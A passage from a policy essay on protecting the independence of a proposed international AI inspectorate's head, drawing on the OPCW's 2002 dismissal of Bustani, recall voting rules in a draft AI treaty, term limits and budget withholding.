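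This would hardly deter a government that wants to remove a head. The judgment came 15 months after the vote, when less than two years of Bustani's term remained. Three years' pay at Pfirter's net base salary of $142,813 comes to about $430,000, before allowances and deductions. The OPCW had to pay the award, so all its members bore the cost, including the seven that had voted against the dismissal.

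Some lawyers think the tribunal judged a political act as if it were a staffing matter. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation is an employee but also has a constitutional role, which the judges largely ignored. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004) asks in its subtitle whether this was "constitutionalism in disguise", meaning that a staff court had, without saying so, limited what member states may do. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* welcomes the same result because it strengthens the autonomy of international organisations.

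The critics are right that member states need some control over a person who decides what they hear about each other, and the tribunal left them that control, provided they give reasons and hold a hearing. Founders can avoid the argument about jurisdiction by settling the question in the contract, as UNESCO did for its head in 1999. OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), adopted for Pfirter, let him resign on six months' notice but do not mention removal or a tribunal.

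### Recall in a draft AI treaty

*Article III* of the companion text to MIRI's draft agreement would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW. Its executive council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) would always have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten for two years at a time. The council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall her.

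Appointment and recall both require a "two-thirds majority", but the article does not specify two-thirds of what. A quorum also requires two-thirds of the members, or ten, to be present.

| Two-thirds of | Votes needed to recall the head | Votes the five permanent members need from others |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 members | 10 | 5 |
| The members present, at a bare quorum of 10 | 7 | 2 |
| The members voting yes or no, with 10 present and 3 abstaining | 5 | 0 |

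On the last reading, the five permanent members could dismiss the head without anyone else's vote. They seldom agree, but an inspectorate that found fault with all of them might unite them. Six of the other members could prevent the vote by staying away, because the remaining nine would not be a quorum. But they would have to defy the great powers openly, as only seven of the 98 governments did in 2002. The article uses the words "present and voting" for one other kind of decision, on technical changes, so lawyers could argue either that the drafters meant the same rule to apply to recall or that they left it out on purpose.

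Refusing the head a second term would be easier than recalling her. If renewal counts as an appointment and the required majority is counted across all 15 members, she needs ten votes to stay, so any six governments could remove her after four years without giving a reason.

*Article III* sets no grounds for recalling the head and provides no hearing or appeal. It also lacks the OPCW's ban on staff taking instructions and the matching promise by states not to influence them. Governments would have strong reasons to try to influence the head, who could change limits on computing and the boundaries of banned research for 30 days without the council's approval if delay would pose a security risk. The founders should put the ban and the promise in the article that creates the agency, and require ten votes out of all 15 for recall.

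They should also limit the grounds for removing the head to serious misconduct and inability to do the job. Three judges, drawn by lot from a list that members had approved in advance, could hear the accusation and the head's answer within 60 days. The council could vote on removal only if the judges found the accusation proved. Until then the head would stay in office, unless the judges suspended her and put her deputy in charge.

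Under these rules, the members could not remove a head who was honest but ran the organisation badly. Mahley argued that no international body can work without its members' support, and the problem he raised is real. The founders could allow dismissal without fault but make it difficult. Dismissal might require the votes of three-quarters of all member states, which would have been 109 in 2002, and full pay for the rest of the head's term. A state with a finding pending against it could not propose the motion. A threatened head might keep a case open to protect herself, so that bar should lapse after six months.

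### A head who wants another job

A head whom nobody can dismiss may still want something from governments, such as another post. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, stood for UN Secretary-General in 2026. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and that candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). All five permanent members also sit on the IAEA's Board.

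In September 2025 the General Assembly advised candidates who hold posts in the UN system to consider suspending that work during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest. The advice is not binding. The Security Council held its first informal poll on 30 July 2026, and on 7 September Grossi was reporting to the IAEA's Board that the agency's lack of information about Iran's uranium and bombed enrichment plants was "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

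Two days later, the Board passed a resolution proposed by the United States, Britain, France and Germany to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Grossi needed the consent of both the United States, Britain and France, which had supported the resolution, and Russia and China, which had opposed it.

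Iran's mission in Vienna told the IAEA to stop its "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced reporting", according to Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Its ambassador called the resolution a "political tool". Grossi said giving inspectors access would have "positive repercussions" for Iran. Earlier, in response to the charge that his reports led to war, he had said that an attack is a political decision.

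None of this shows that Grossi's candidacy affected his reports. The Board had found Iran in breach in June 2025, more than a year before the first poll, over uranium traces that the agency had spent years investigating. The polls also do not suggest that he won votes in exchange for findings. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged him and eight discouraged him, including three permanent members, according to leaked results in Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. Only two permanent members had opposed the resolution on Iran, so at least one of the three must have been among its sponsors. The result does not rule out that he sought votes through his reports, because such an attempt could have failed.

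Grossi's candidacy did harm whatever his motives were, because people could read a severe report as a bid for Western votes and a mild one as a bid for Russia's and China's. Neither he nor his inspectors could disprove those readings.

By 4 December 2026, the Security Council had still not agreed on any of the eight candidates to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general, although his term was due to end on 31 December (Arab News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth poll with 11 votes, but two permanent members opposed her. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said the Council might have to consider a caretaker. An AI inspectorate could face the same deadlock, since MIRI's draft would let any six of the 15 members keep the head's post empty. The founders should choose a deputy at the same time as the head, and let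 the deputy take over automatically if the post falls vacant.

### Terms of office and later posts

One candidate for Secretary-General, Ivonne Baki of Ecuador, proposed a single five-year term so that the holder could make hard decisions without worrying about re-election. The argument is stronger for the head of an inspectorate, whose hard decisions concern the states that vote on reappointment. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* notes that when governments clash with the head of an organisation, usually the dispute fades, the head fails to win another term, or the government leaves. Governments can refuse a new term without bringing charges, and a tribunal is unlikely to order a reappointment.

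A single seven-year term would remove this threat and mean fewer contests over the post, four in 28 years instead of seven with four-year terms. But the members would have to live with a bad choice for longer, so they might choose a cautious candidate nobody objected to. Seven years also fits the proposed removal rules better than ten would, because those rules make it hard to remove someone who is merely mediocre.

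A head who cannot be reappointed will think about her next job sooner, so a single-term rule needs to come with limits on the posts she can take afterwards. The General Assembly set a precedent in 1946 when it advised members not to offer a retiring Secretary-General a government post, at least immediately, because he would know many governments' secrets. It placed the responsibility on the governments as well as on the Secretary-General.

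An AI inspectorate could turn that advice into a rule:

- No member nominates the head for another international post while she is in office or for two years afterwards.
- She takes no job with a government or an AI company during those two years, and the body continues to pay her.
- A head who wants to campaign sooner resigns first, and hands her open cases to the deputy.

The first rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because a government has to make the nomination and does so in public. The rule on government jobs would be hard on career diplomats. Bustani returned to Brazil's foreign service and became Brazil's ambassador in London, and few people like him would accept a post that permanently barred them from their profession. A paid two-year wait seems a reasonable compromise. Requiring resignation could also let a state remove a tough head by offering to support her for a more senior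 job, though the two-year wait would make that offer less tempting.

### Withholding money

Unlike a lender, an inspectorate cannot fund itself from interest, so a government could stop most of its inspections by withholding about a fifth of its budget. Suppose the budget is $100 million, and $70 million goes on salaries, rent and other costs that the body cannot cut quickly. The remaining $30 million pays for travel, instruments and laboratory work. If a member that owes 22 per cent of the budget does not pay, the body has $8 million left for inspections, a cut of 73 per cent.

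The OPCW went through a milder version of this. In 2002, according to the Arms Control Association, the State Department's spokesman said the organisation was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections. Washington blamed Bustani's management, while he blamed late payment and budgets that Washington had held down. Both may have contributed, but the financial rules made late payment especially damaging. The OPCW could spend only the cash it had, and money that arrived after the end of the year went back to members as a surplus. In 2001 it spent €56 million of the €59.6 million it was due. A state that paid in January instead of December could prevent inspections while still paying everything it owed. An inspectorate should be able to carry late payments forward and spend them on the inspections it had postponed.

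Part of the OPCW's income also came from the states it inspected, which had to reimburse the cost of checking that they had destroyed their weapons. In 2000 one state destroyed less than planned, so the OPCW did not carry out the related inspections or receive the income it expected from them. An AI inspectorate that charged data centres for each visit would have the same problem, and its managers might hesitate to offend the sites that paid the most.

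The usual penalty for arrears is the loss of a vote. One of the 35 members of the IAEA's Board could not vote on Iran in September 2026 because it had not paid, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades*. At the OPCW, a member loses its vote when it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. This rule is hardest on small states. The smallest contributors on the UN's scale pay 0.001 per cent, which would be €600 a year on a budget of €60 million, so one of them could lose its vote over a debt of €1,200. The United States owed €1.6 million in 2002, less than two months' worth of its contribution, and could still vote to dismiss Bustani. About 15 states at that session could not vote because of their debts.

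A fairer rule would suspend a member's vote on the budget and on whether the head stays once its payment was six months late, and would ignore debts below, say, $10,000. A large contributor could still decide that withholding the money was worth losing the vote.

*Article III* would fund its agency through assessed contributions based on the UN's scale, with a floor and a ceiling set by the executive council. On the scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20. The two states with the most AI computing to inspect would therefore pay about 42 per cent of the agency's costs. A ceiling of 10 per cent each would reduce their influence over the agency, but it would raise the other members' share from 58 to 80 per cent. Each of those members would pay over a third more, and many that have few chips of their own might question why they should pay to inspect other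 countries' chips.

A deposit would protect the budget without shifting costs between members. Each member would deposit a year's contribution when it joined, and the body would draw on a state's own deposit whenever that state failed to pay. In the example above, the member that owed 22 per cent would have $22 million on deposit, so inspections could continue for a year while governments argued. The body should keep the money in several currencies and countries, out of reach of any one member's sanctions.

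The deposit would also help when a state leaves the body. The United States left UNESCO because it disliked how the Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, ran it, and stayed away for almost two decades. A treaty could require two years' notice, with contributions due throughout, and return the deposit only after the state had paid them. These rules would give the other members time to revise the budget, though a determined government could still leave.

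Voluntary gifts cause trouble when the donor decides what they are for. A government that gave $5 million for inspections in a rival's territory would be choosing the target, even if the inspectors worked impartially. The IAEA paid for part of its monitoring of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran from voluntary contributions, which kept the work going but left it dependent on donors who could stop giving. *Article III* sensibly allows gifts for safety research, training and similar work, and leaves inspections to the regular budget. If the inspectorate ever needed gifts for inspections, it should put them in a common fund and let no donor name a country or a site.

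Members that pay the budget in full can still interfere by controlling its details. Bustani objected to a document that would have taken inspection planning away from the secretariat, and warned that too much regulation could let states "influence, and even predict" when inspections might occur. If a council approves the number of visits to each country in each quarter, every data centre can work out roughly when to expect one. The council should instead approve a total for several years at a time and leave the schedule to the head. If members cannot agree on the next budget, the old one should continue, adjusted for inflation, so that a state cannot cut off the money by refusing to agree.
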